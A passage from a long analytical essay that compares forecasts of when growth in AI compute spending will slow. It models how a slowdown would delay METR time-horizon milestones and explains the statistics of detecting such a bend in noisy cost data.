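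Moving compute from customers to training reduces revenue. If Anthropic spends 30 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, moving $1 billion a quarter from inference to training would cost it up to $3.3 billion in sales, a fifth of its third-quarter revenue. It would probably drop its least profitable work first, so the loss would be smaller. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud suppliers. This should make such moves easier. However, Anthropic was buying expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, so it probably had little spare capacity to move.

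## Projections that combine the limits

Money, construction time, chip supply and how developers divide their computing all affect one another. For example, a chip shortage raises rents, which uses up a developer's cash sooner. Most forecasters simplify by projecting one quantity, such as the cost of the largest cluster or the world's AI power capacity, and lowering its growth rate where they expect the tightest limit. Their growth rates look far apart partly because they describe different quantities.

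### Where forecasters put the bend

OpenAI's own plans include a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues started from the company's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would continue at the final year's rate after that. They project that OpenAI's research compute will grow about 3.3x a year until roughly 2028. The delays they calculate imply growth of only 1.3x to 1.5x a year afterwards. The forecast is probably out of date. The Information's headline figure was $350 billion, while OpenAI's July 2026 plan came to $856 billion, although the two may not cover the same costs or years.

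Growth in OpenAI's targets for power capacity slows slightly earlier. Epoch AI suggests reading the forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 as 12, which would mean growth of 2.5x a year from 2025. The trade publication Converge Digest gives the target for 2030 as 30 gigawatts, which would require growth of only 1.36x a year from 2027. The 2030 target may be incomplete, though, because a company has little reason to settle all its plans four years ahead.

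*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) projects a slowdown from the rising cost of a frontier training system, meaning all the chips that can work on one run. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026, which would raise computing power about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. The full cost of such a system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or 2.35x a year. At that pace it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI is far more capable by then.

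Once funding stops rising, computing power grows only through better price-performance, at about 1.4x a year. Nesov calculates that computing power would rise some 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold rise at the slower rate would take ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years, until about 2050.

One commenter replied that growth would fall only to 1.56x a year, because chip factories would keep expanding and weaker demand would reduce chip designers' profit margins. Nesov answered that removing those margins could cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. At 1.56x a year, the 2,000-fold rise would still take 17 years, so they disagree about how long the slow period would last.

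Nesov's projection for 2026 has held up well. He expected a system of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and in November Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million. The growth he projects after that looks harder to achieve, because 3.55x a year from mid-2026 would give over 7 million by January 2028, twice the planned size of Meta's Hyperion. Unless developers link several sites for one training run, the largest system will fall behind his projection before funding stops rising.

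Two related forecasts cover the world's AI compute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the first, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), in April 2025. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027, and the leading developer's compute to grow 3.4x a year as its share of the total rose. He got the global figure by multiplying yearly growth of 1.65x in chip production by 1.35x in chip efficiency. After 2027, he expected a wafer shortage to cut production growth to about 1.25x a year.

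Dean's projections have been slightly too low so far. He projected that 18 million H100-equivalents would exist by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 20 million. He also expected AI data-centre spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, about a year later than it probably will.

The second forecast is the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's position in AI. It measures capacity in gigawatts. World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Annual growth has slowed from 3.4x to about 2.2x, and the team expects it to fall to 1.25x by 2031, when capacity would be around 370 gigawatts. The team attributes the expected slowdown to a shortage of EUV lithography machines.

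In an earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the last rate, 1.25x, comes from extending a newer AI Futures Project estimate by one year with a logistic curve. That estimate was 300 gigawatts in 2030, down from 435 in the group's 2025 forecast. The rate therefore depends more on the curve's shape than on the number of EUV machines, which sets an upper bound. About 700 machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. The forecast requires roughly 40% of that output, more than three times AI's 12% share of advanced logic dies in 2025.

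Financing may run short before hardware does. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, more than any of the country's canal, railway or telecom booms took. Europe 2031 puts just under 70% of world capacity in the United States, or about 250 gigawatts by 2031. Even its slowed path therefore requires a larger American build-out than the one Van Nieuwerburgh expects, which would already set a record.

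Epoch AI's investment scenarios follow the purchase price of the hardware in the largest cluster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three paths:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | What happens | Growth in spending after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | AI progress disappoints, and developers only finish clusters already under construction | none |
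| Median | $200 billion | the past trend of about 3x a year continues, until power and chips limit it | 20% a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, until power limits growth | 30% a year |

Epoch AI first set the median at $300 billion and the aggressive scenario at $2 trillion. It lowered both after adding up the power needed for all training runs in each scenario. The revised median needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, and the aggressive scenario about 700 gigawatts.

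Epoch AI compared these totals with an expected world capacity of around 100 gigawatts in 2030. That forecast now looks much too low, since 30 gigawatts growing 2.2x a year would pass 100 gigawatts in mid-2027. The original median of $300 billion may therefore have been the better estimate. The aggressive scenario still needs more than twice the capacity that the AI Futures Project expects.

The conservative scenario is close to being proved wrong. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of a campus's cost to computing equipment, so $30 billion buys the equipment for little more than one gigawatt. Hyperion, as planned, would need about two gigawatts even if its chips did twice as much computing per watt as OpenAI's did in 2025. The scenario can now come true only if developers never devote such a site to a single training run.

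### The forecasts on a common footing

The table shows all forecasts as growth in compute so that they are easier to compare. For forecasts in gigawatts, compute growth is power growth multiplied by 1.33, because OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year while its power capacity grew 3x. For Epoch AI's scenarios, the conversion uses the study's assumption that price-performance improves 1.3x a year.

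| Forecast | Quantity and starting level | Growth before the bend | Bend | Growth after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending, in Whitfill and colleagues | one developer's research compute, about $9 billion in 2025 | 3.3x | about 2028 | 1.3x–1.5x | company's budget forecast |
| OpenAI's power targets | one developer's capacity, 1.9 GW in 2025 | 3.3x | end of 2027 | 1.8x | company's targets |
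| Nesov | largest training system, $22–28 billion in 2026 | 3.55x | 2027–2029 | 1.4x | funding stops rising |
| Dean | world AI compute, 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 | 2.25x | after 2027 | 1.7x | wafer supply |
| Europe 2031 | world AI capacity, 30 GW at the start of 2026 | 2.9x | gradual, to 2031 | 1.7x | EUV machines |
| Epoch AI, median | largest cluster, about $10 billion under construction in 2025 | 3.9x | 2030 | 1.6x | power and chips |
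| Epoch AI, conservative | same | not given | when current projects finish | 1.3x | disappointing progress |

In all the forecasts, compute grows by 1.3x to 1.8x a year after the slowdown. Much of this agreement comes from a shared assumption that chips improve by 1.3x to 1.4x a year regardless of budgets. Excluding that improvement, growth ranges from zero to about 36% a year. The forecasts are also not independent, because Europe 2031 builds on the AI Futures Project's work.

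The forecasts differ more on when spending growth will slow. Among those that give a date, the dates range from the end of 2027 to 2030, and three more years of growth at 3x a year would multiply spending by 27.

One forecast of an earlier slowdown has already failed. In August 2025 the market research firm Omdia expected sales of AI data-centre chips to reach $207 billion that year and $286 billion by 2030, growth of less than 7% a year. By late 2026 Nvidia's data-centre business alone was bringing in $107.6 billion a quarter.

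### An illustration with falling growth rates

This calculation shows how a gradual slowdown would affect one developer's compute bill. The bill starts at $40 billion in 2026, roughly Anthropic's annualised bill in the third quarter. The four growth rates are assumptions. The first, 2.5x, is the pace at which OpenAI expects to add power capacity until 2027. The second, 1.7x, is about the growth that remains once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. The third, 1.4x, is close to the rate OpenAI's targets imply after 2027, and the fourth, 1.25x, is between Epoch AI's figures of 20% and 30%.

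*$40 billion × 2.5 × 1.7 × 1.4 × 1.25 = $298 billion*

The bill in 2030 is about seven times today's, compared with more than $10 trillion if it kept growing 4x a year. Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them by 10% raises the result by 10%. They differ in how uncertain they are. One way to compare them is to replace each rate in turn with the one for the following year, as if the slowdown came early, or for the preceding year, as if it came late:

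| Year | Assumed growth | Bill that year | 2030 bill with a lower rate | 2030 bill with a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5x | $100 billion | $202 billion (1.7x) | $476 billion (4x) |
| 2028 | 1.7x | $170 billion | $245 billion (1.4x) | $438 billion (2.5x) |
| 2029 | 1.4x | $238 billion | $266 billion (1.25x) | $361 billion (1.7x) |
| 2030 | 1.25x | $298 billion | $238 billion (no growth) | $333 billion (1.4x) |

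The rate for 2027 affects the result most, because that is when the recent pace and a slower one differ most. The starting level matters less. Starting from the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spending in 2026 would give $372 billion.

Shifting the whole slowdown by a year changes the bill much more than changing any single growth rate. If the slowdown came a year later, with growth of 4x, 2.5x, 1.7x and 1.4x, the bill would reach $952 billion. If it came a year earlier and growth ended in 2030, the bill would be $119 billion. Two years' uncertainty about timing therefore produces an eightfold range.

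The central result is plausible in scale. The five yearly bills from 2026 to 2030 total $846 billion, close to the $856 billion in OpenAI's July plan. This check is rough because two of the rates come from OpenAI's own targets. In 2025, OpenAI paid about $15 billion for an average of about 1.25 gigawatts of capacity. At that price, $298 billion would rent about 25 gigawatts, which would cost around $1 trillion to build.

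If the largest training run accounted for 6% to 10% of the bill, as GPT-4.5's did, it would cost $18 billion to $30 billion in 2030. That is at least 36 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's, so even with a marked slowdown, training runs could become far more expensive than any known today.

### From slower compute to slower capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues built a small model to estimate how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. It has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective training compute:

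*Y = F(A × C)*

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Under these conditions, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. (Growth here means relative growth.) If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, then

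*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute*

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

The main assumption, in the second equation, is that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this partly for simplicity. In an appendix they add human researchers, whose number has grown about 1.6x a year at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including researchers changes the result little.

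Whitfill and colleagues tested a different part of the model, the claim that γ is constant. If it is, a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes for models built with the same algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes that share a training method. They estimated the models' time horizons, mostly from benchmark scores, and fitted a single slope to 30 data points. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level (the shared-slope R-squared).

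The line flattened somewhat among the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the minimum needed for the same training result raised the R-squared to 0.949.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also provides no evidence about the second equation, because algorithms did not change within either family, and the role of experimental compute remains an assumption.

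In their forecast, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would on the old trend. Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them takes place after the bend:

*delay = (M − T) × (old growth ÷ new growth − 1)*

M is the date on which the milestone was due on the old trend, and T is the date of the bend. If a milestone due one to two years after the bend is delayed by four years, growth has fallen to between a fifth and a third of its old rate. This gives the estimate of 1.3x to 1.5x a year for OpenAI's compute. In the middle of that range, each additional year of old-trend progress that a milestone requires adds almost three years of delay.

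If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks increases from two years to seven.

The same model can be used to project capabilities from the $298 billion illustration. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year and research keeps its share of spending, the time horizon would double about every six months in 2027 but only every thirteen months in 2030.

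The effect might take longer to appear than the forecast implies. Whitfill and colleagues treat the adjustment of algorithmic progress as immediate because its half-life is only months while compute grows fast. But in their equation, the adjustment slows in proportion to compute growth, so if that growth fell from 3.3x to 1.4x a year, the half-life would be about 3.5 times as long. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding both compute and staff. The commenter also guessed that a sharp compute slowdown by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

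Recent data suggest that the 2029 baseline is too late. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024, half the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues used, although the faster pace could be an artefact. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in a year. If a model with a 16-hour horizon exists in 2026, models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability before a slowdown that begins in 2028, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone.

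The faster pace also weakens the derivation, which depends on steady growth in both compute and capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If capabilities can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, the ratio between the two is not constant.

### Automated research could break the link

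Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their model, which is that if AI systems could do the work of researchers, algorithms might keep improving quickly, or even accelerate, without more compute. Their model assumes that this scenario, known as a software-only singularity, won't happen. They write that the model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins.

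Some evidence now suggests that AI is speeding up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. The investigators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

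The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

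Some forecasters have changed their views sharply in response. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration predicts superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's result into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace all of a developer's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

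That would be before nearly all the bends in the table, including the one after 2027 in the AI Futures Project's own compute forecast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) explained that the group had also expected training compute to grow more slowly. The group therefore sees a compute slowdown as compatible with a burst of AI progress. Its July scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes much slower progress, but as a policy that governments should choose, so it is not evidence of a natural slowdown.

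The model of Whitfill and colleagues can be used to calculate how much automation would have to speed up algorithmic progress to offset slower growth in training compute. They estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5x a year, with a wide interval of 1.9x to 37x. If compute growth fell from 5x to 1.4x a year, algorithms would have to improve 12.5x a year (5 × 3.5 ÷ 1.4) to keep the time horizon on its old path. That is twice the present pace on a log scale.

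How hard it would be to achieve algorithmic progress of 12.5x a year depends on whether labour can replace experiments. In the appendix that includes researchers, labour has a weight of about two-thirds and experimental compute one-third. If experimental compute also grows 1.4x a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 45x a year to reach 12.5x, compared with only about 6x to keep algorithmic progress at its present 3.5x. AI might provide 45x growth briefly when it first takes over research, but sustaining it would be very difficult because running AI researchers also takes compute.

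The AI Futures Project's earlier work gives some support to a compute bottleneck. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better automated coding matters less as a developer runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends on AI getting better at choosing which experiments to run. METR's evidence cannot settle how far that acceleration could go, because it comes from a company whose compute bill was still growing about 4x a year.

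## How long a slowdown takes to show in the data

Most forecasters who expect spending growth to slow think the slowdown will start between 2027 and 2030. Outsiders will notice it some time after it starts, because a growth rate fitted to a few noisy data points is very uncertain.

The growth rate of spending on record training runs is hard to estimate because release dates are irregular, few developers still disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their costs, and the estimates themselves are uncertain. In Epoch AI's 2023 cost study, Cottier put the true cost of a typical run at about twice his better estimate, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 10 times. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 OOM. Errors that affect every estimate equally, such as a wrong assumption about how long chips last, shift the whole trend line without changing its slope. The noise that affects the growth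 estimate is therefore somewhat smaller, and 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two, is a reasonable value.

### The standard error of a growth rate

When a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost, the standard error of its slope is

*SE = σ ÷ √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)*

Here σ is the typical scatter of the estimates around the line, tᵢ is the date of each estimate in years, and t̄ is the average date. For n estimates spaced Δ years apart, this becomes

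*SE = σ ÷ (Δ × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))*

If growth halves from 0.54 to 0.27 OOM a year (from 3.5x to about 1.9x), the slowdown takes about two and a half years to show, given four cost estimates a year and noise of 0.3 OOM. The new slope is two standard errors below the old one once the standard error falls to 0.135. Nine estimates give a standard error of 0.155, and ten give 0.132.

Audited quarterly spending is much more precise. If its noise is 0.05 OOM, or about 12%, the standard error is 0.141 after three quarters and 0.089 after four, so the same slowdown becomes detectable after four quarters.

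The wait also depends on the size of the slowdown:

| Change in growth | One cost estimate a year | Four cost estimates a year | Quarterly accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x to 2.5x | 6 years | 3.75 years | 5 quarters |
| 3.5x to 1.9x | 4 years | 2.5 years | 4 quarters |
| 3.5x to no growth | 3 years | 1.75 years | 3 quarters |

One estimate a year is closer to what companies now disclose. Halving the noise in the estimates shortens the time needed to detect a slowdown by more than a third, compared with about a fifth for doubling the number of estimates each year.

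Noise of 0.05 OOM may be too low for a fast-growing developer. Anthropic's compute bill rose 76% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Steady growth of 4x a year would have raised it 41%, a difference of almost 0.1 OOM. With noise of 0.1 OOM, the wait in the middle row would be five quarters.

Price changes can distort the data for longer. A one-off 37% rise in chip rents adds 0.14 OOM to spending, enough to offset six months of the slowdown in the middle row. Company accounts also cover all computing, not just training.

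### Why the real wait is probably longer

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly, but that slope is also an estimate. The 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues gave for 2016 to 2023, 2.0x to 2.9x, implies a standard error of about 0.05 OOM, which adds three months to the two and a half years. The choice of baseline matters more. A fall to 1.9x a year would take almost five years to show if the baseline were their 2.4x instead of 3.5x.

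The estimate also assumes that the forecaster knows when the slowdown began. A forecaster who has to search for the date tests many possible breaks, and one of them may look convincing by chance, so the evidence has to be stronger. Requiring three standard errors instead of two would lengthen the wait to three and a quarter years.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Successive estimates often share a guess about chip utilisation or prices, and a drift in that guess looks like a change in growth. If half of each error carried over into the next estimate, the slowdown would again take three and a quarter years to show.

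Even under ideal conditions, a forecaster has an even chance of seeing a two-standard-error gap after two and a half years, because the fitted change in slope is as likely to fall below the true change as above it. For an 80% chance, the wait is again three and a quarter years. It rises to a little over five years if the forecaster must also search for the date of the slowdown and the errors are correlated. Quarterly accounts would show the slowdown sooner, with about an 85% chance after four quarters if the other assumptions hold.

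The formula overestimates the wait because it fits a new line after the break and ignores the level at which the old line ended. If spending did not jump at the break and forecasters knew the old line exactly, they could compare each new estimate with that line, and six estimates, or a year and a half of data, would be enough. But the public estimates for Grok 4 alone range from $500 million to $800 million, so nobody knows the old line that well.

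### How early outliers produced a false slowdown

An apparent slowdown can come from the choice of data. In Cottier's 2023 study, training cost grew 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for large-scale systems, compared with about 0.5 for all systems.

He attributed most of the difference to outliers, especially DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo programs. AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, was 3.7 orders of magnitude above the trend line for all systems. Runs that use unusually large amounts of compute near the start of a series raise that end of the fitted line and make it flatter. The selection rule strengthened this effect. A system counted as large-scale only if it had used far more compute than was normal for its time, so the sample gave extra weight to outliers, and the most extreme ones came early.

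Cottier still thought the evidence was strong enough to conclude that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly. He suggested that the slowdown might be arriving sooner than Cotra had expected, and the low growth rate contributed to his forecast that spending would reach 1% of US GDP in 2040. If spending had grown by 0.2 OOM a year from Minerva, the most expensive system in his data, the record in July 2025 would have been about $13 million. Grok 4 cost almost 40 times that amount, and about five times the figure from the faster trend.

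The starting date also had a large effect. Across all systems released from September 2015 onwards, cost grew an estimated 0.44 OOM a year. When Cottier started in late October 2017, after the last AlphaGo system, the estimate rose to 0.58. Dropping 18 of the 101 systems therefore changed the estimate by about as much as the slowdown in the first row of the table above.

A smaller dataset gave an even more misleading result, an apparent sharp slowdown. Cottier also estimated the training cost of 48 systems from the actual Nvidia chips used. Their cost grew 0.84 OOM (6.9x) a year before September 2015 and 0.35 OOM (2.2x) a year afterwards, and the 90% intervals did not overlap. But the earlier rate came from only nine systems. In the full dataset, growth was 0.55 OOM a year before that date and 0.44 afterwards, a difference well within the uncertainty.

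Long gaps between records are also weak evidence of a slowdown. AlphaGo Zero's cost record in the full dataset stood for about four years, although earlier records had lasted two years or less. By December 2026, Grok 4's record had stood for only 17 months.

Secrecy can make growth look slower than it is, even when every published estimate is correct. Epoch AI's counts of large models include only publicly announced ones whose training compute it can estimate. Suppose leading developers stop publishing details, and over two years the largest known run goes from matching the true largest to being half its size. Actual growth of 3.5x a year would then look like 2.5x.

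Epoch AI later found similar growth rates in compute whether it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models, and whether the data began in 2017, 2018 or 2019. These checks strengthen the evidence for the long-run trend, but because they cover the whole period, they do little to prevent misreading the last year or two.

### Testing for a change of growth rate

A line with a kink always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it can bend to follow the noise. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. A common measure is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which for normally distributed errors is

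*BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln n*

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower score is preferred, and a difference of more than ten points usually counts as very strong evidence. A kink adds two parameters, the second slope and the date of the change. With 10 points, it has to reduce the squared error by 37% to pay for them, but with 100 points a 9% reduction is enough. A logistic adds only one parameter to the exponential, its ceiling.

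Researchers can also check the models with cross-validation, fitting each one to part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the rest. A model that has mostly fit noise tends to predict the rest badly.

In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose growth rate changes at a break, one that can also jump in level at the break, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. It repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data and excluded any break that left fewer than ten AI models on one side.

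For frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest at their release, the kinked exponential clearly outperformed the simple one. Its BIC was 37.9 points better, or 20.9 points better without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It also did better in every resample, with or without those two models. The best estimate for the date of the change was January 2018, though without the two AlphaGo models it could have come at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019.

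The study's evidence that growth had slowed was stronger than its evidence for the new rate. Compute grew an estimated 3.3x a year after the kink with the two AlphaGo models included, and 4.2x without them. Allowing a jump at the kink raised these estimates to about 4.4x and 4.8x. Epoch AI was also unsure why growth had slowed. It suggested that early experiments had been small relative to the computing available, so they could grow very quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

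The slowdown took years to establish. Epoch AI saw signs of it in 2022, and in 2023 Lohn found that a line with a kink around 2017 fitted Epoch's data much better than a straight line. Both findings came at least four years after the slowdown most likely began.

The results differed for other groups of models. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, but Epoch AI thinks this was because they had caught up with the largest models in other fields. For Google DeepMind's models, BIC favoured a break but cross-validation did not, so Epoch AI kept the simple exponential. For all notable models, the kinked exponential outperformed the simple one in only 42% of resamples. When Epoch AI used only notable models released since February 2022, it estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. More than two years of data were therefore compatible with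 either a severe slowdown or a large acceleration.

The requirement of ten models on each side of a break makes a recent slowdown especially hard to find. If Epoch AI applied the same rule to its cost list, it could not yet test for any break after July 2024, because it has added only two models to the list since then.

### An exponential or a sigmoid past its midpoint

The 2026 dispute over METR's time horizons involved the same problem, though the data were better. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025. It had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

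Comparing those errors isn't valid, because METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon. If they were put into the BIC formula with 15 data points, they would favour the sigmoid by about 35 points, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. That would be nearly as decisive as the evidence for the 2018 slowdown in compute.

The result depends largely on the choice of error measure. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 137 minutes and GPT-4 about 4 minutes. An estimate 20% too low for GPT-5 is off by 27 minutes and adds about 750 to the squared error, while an estimate 50% too low for GPT-4 adds only 4. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error counts for more. The penalty for extra parameters does not correct for a poor choice of error measure.

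Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the error measures differed and that they tested the curves on the data they used to fit them. They make a better argument by modeling an AI's capability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that the product of several staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In their fit, the base model passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. Growth would then continue only if another breakthrough arrived.

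This is a plausible account of how a long exponential could end with little warning. It also implies that the past trend cannot show whether the next breakthrough will arrive in time, which weakens the case for confident forecasts in either direction. Even so, the title of the later conference version, *Position*, replaces the original's question with the claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

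In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR responds that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that a logistic fit is unreliable without one. The sigmoid was also slightly out of date. The most recent model it included came out in November 2025, and by December METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of about five hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, compares the failed fit to official solar power forecasts, which kept predicting that installations would level off while growth continued.

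The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its abilities. Human completion times were measured for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated for the rest (METR, 2026). In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent time horizons more than earlier ones, which lowered some of them by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

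The two forecasts were similar until about July 2026, so only later data could clearly distinguish them. In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that although models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is further evidence against a midpoint in June 2025, at least for tasks that a computer can check.

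The growth rate is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. As with training costs, an error that affects all models equally does not change the slope. The slope could change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

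The unit of measurement can also make growth appear to change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would look like fast growth in the time horizon, followed by a slowdown.

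Even a large acceleration took time to confirm. In March 2025, METR suspected that growth in time horizons had sped up during 2024, but it had only six data points. Its main estimate did not reflect the faster pace until the January 2026 update, as *METR Time Horizons* describes. The change was almost 0.5 OOM a year, nearly twice the slowdown in the main example here, and METR could measure the models directly.

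In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of task that OpenAI's models complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is good evidence that benchmark results overstate performance in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence of a slowdown, because four months is a very short period from which to estimate a growth rate.

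## Signals that separate a slowdown from continued exponential growth

A slowdown would show up last in the cost of finished training runs. Before a developer can complete a larger run, customers or investors must supply the money, the developer must order capacity, builders must construct a data centre, and chip companies must supply the chips. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build and a long run takes most of another year, so weaker demand in late 2026 might not affect the largest runs until 2029. The earlier steps would show a slowdown sooner, but they also respond to many things besides training.

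The table lists the signals in the order in which they should move:

| Signal | Continued exponential growth | A bend | Latest reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand and revenue | developers add more revenue each quarter than in the one before | additions level off or shrink | $33 billion of new annualised revenue in the third quarter, down from $35 billion; US business spending up 0.6% in November |
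| Financing terms | investors supply ever larger sums on similar terms | dearer loans, smaller or postponed deals | hyperscalers can still borrow; weaker borrowers face much worse terms |
| Orders and commitments | orders grow as fast as spending | buyers cut, delay or resell | hyperscalers' backlog above $1.5 trillion; Alibaba may lower its building target |
| Construction | the record for power at one site doubles every ten months | fewer large sites break ground | 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity delayed |
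| Chip deliveries | computing power sold grows 2.5x a year | growth falls well below 2x | Nvidia's data-centre revenue up 110% in a year |
| Compute bills | growth of 3x to 4x a year | growth below 2x for several quarters | Anthropic's bill up about 4x a year |
| Cost of finished runs | new records, each much costlier than the last | records rise slowly or stop | no new public record since July 2025 |

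The first two signals have weakened, while chip deliveries and compute bills are still growing fast. This pattern fits the early stages of a lasting slowdown, but it also fits a temporary dip in demand.

### Customer demand and revenue

When revenue grows exponentially, the amount added each quarter grows at the same rate. Shrinking additions are therefore an early sign of a slowdown, even while total revenue is still rising.

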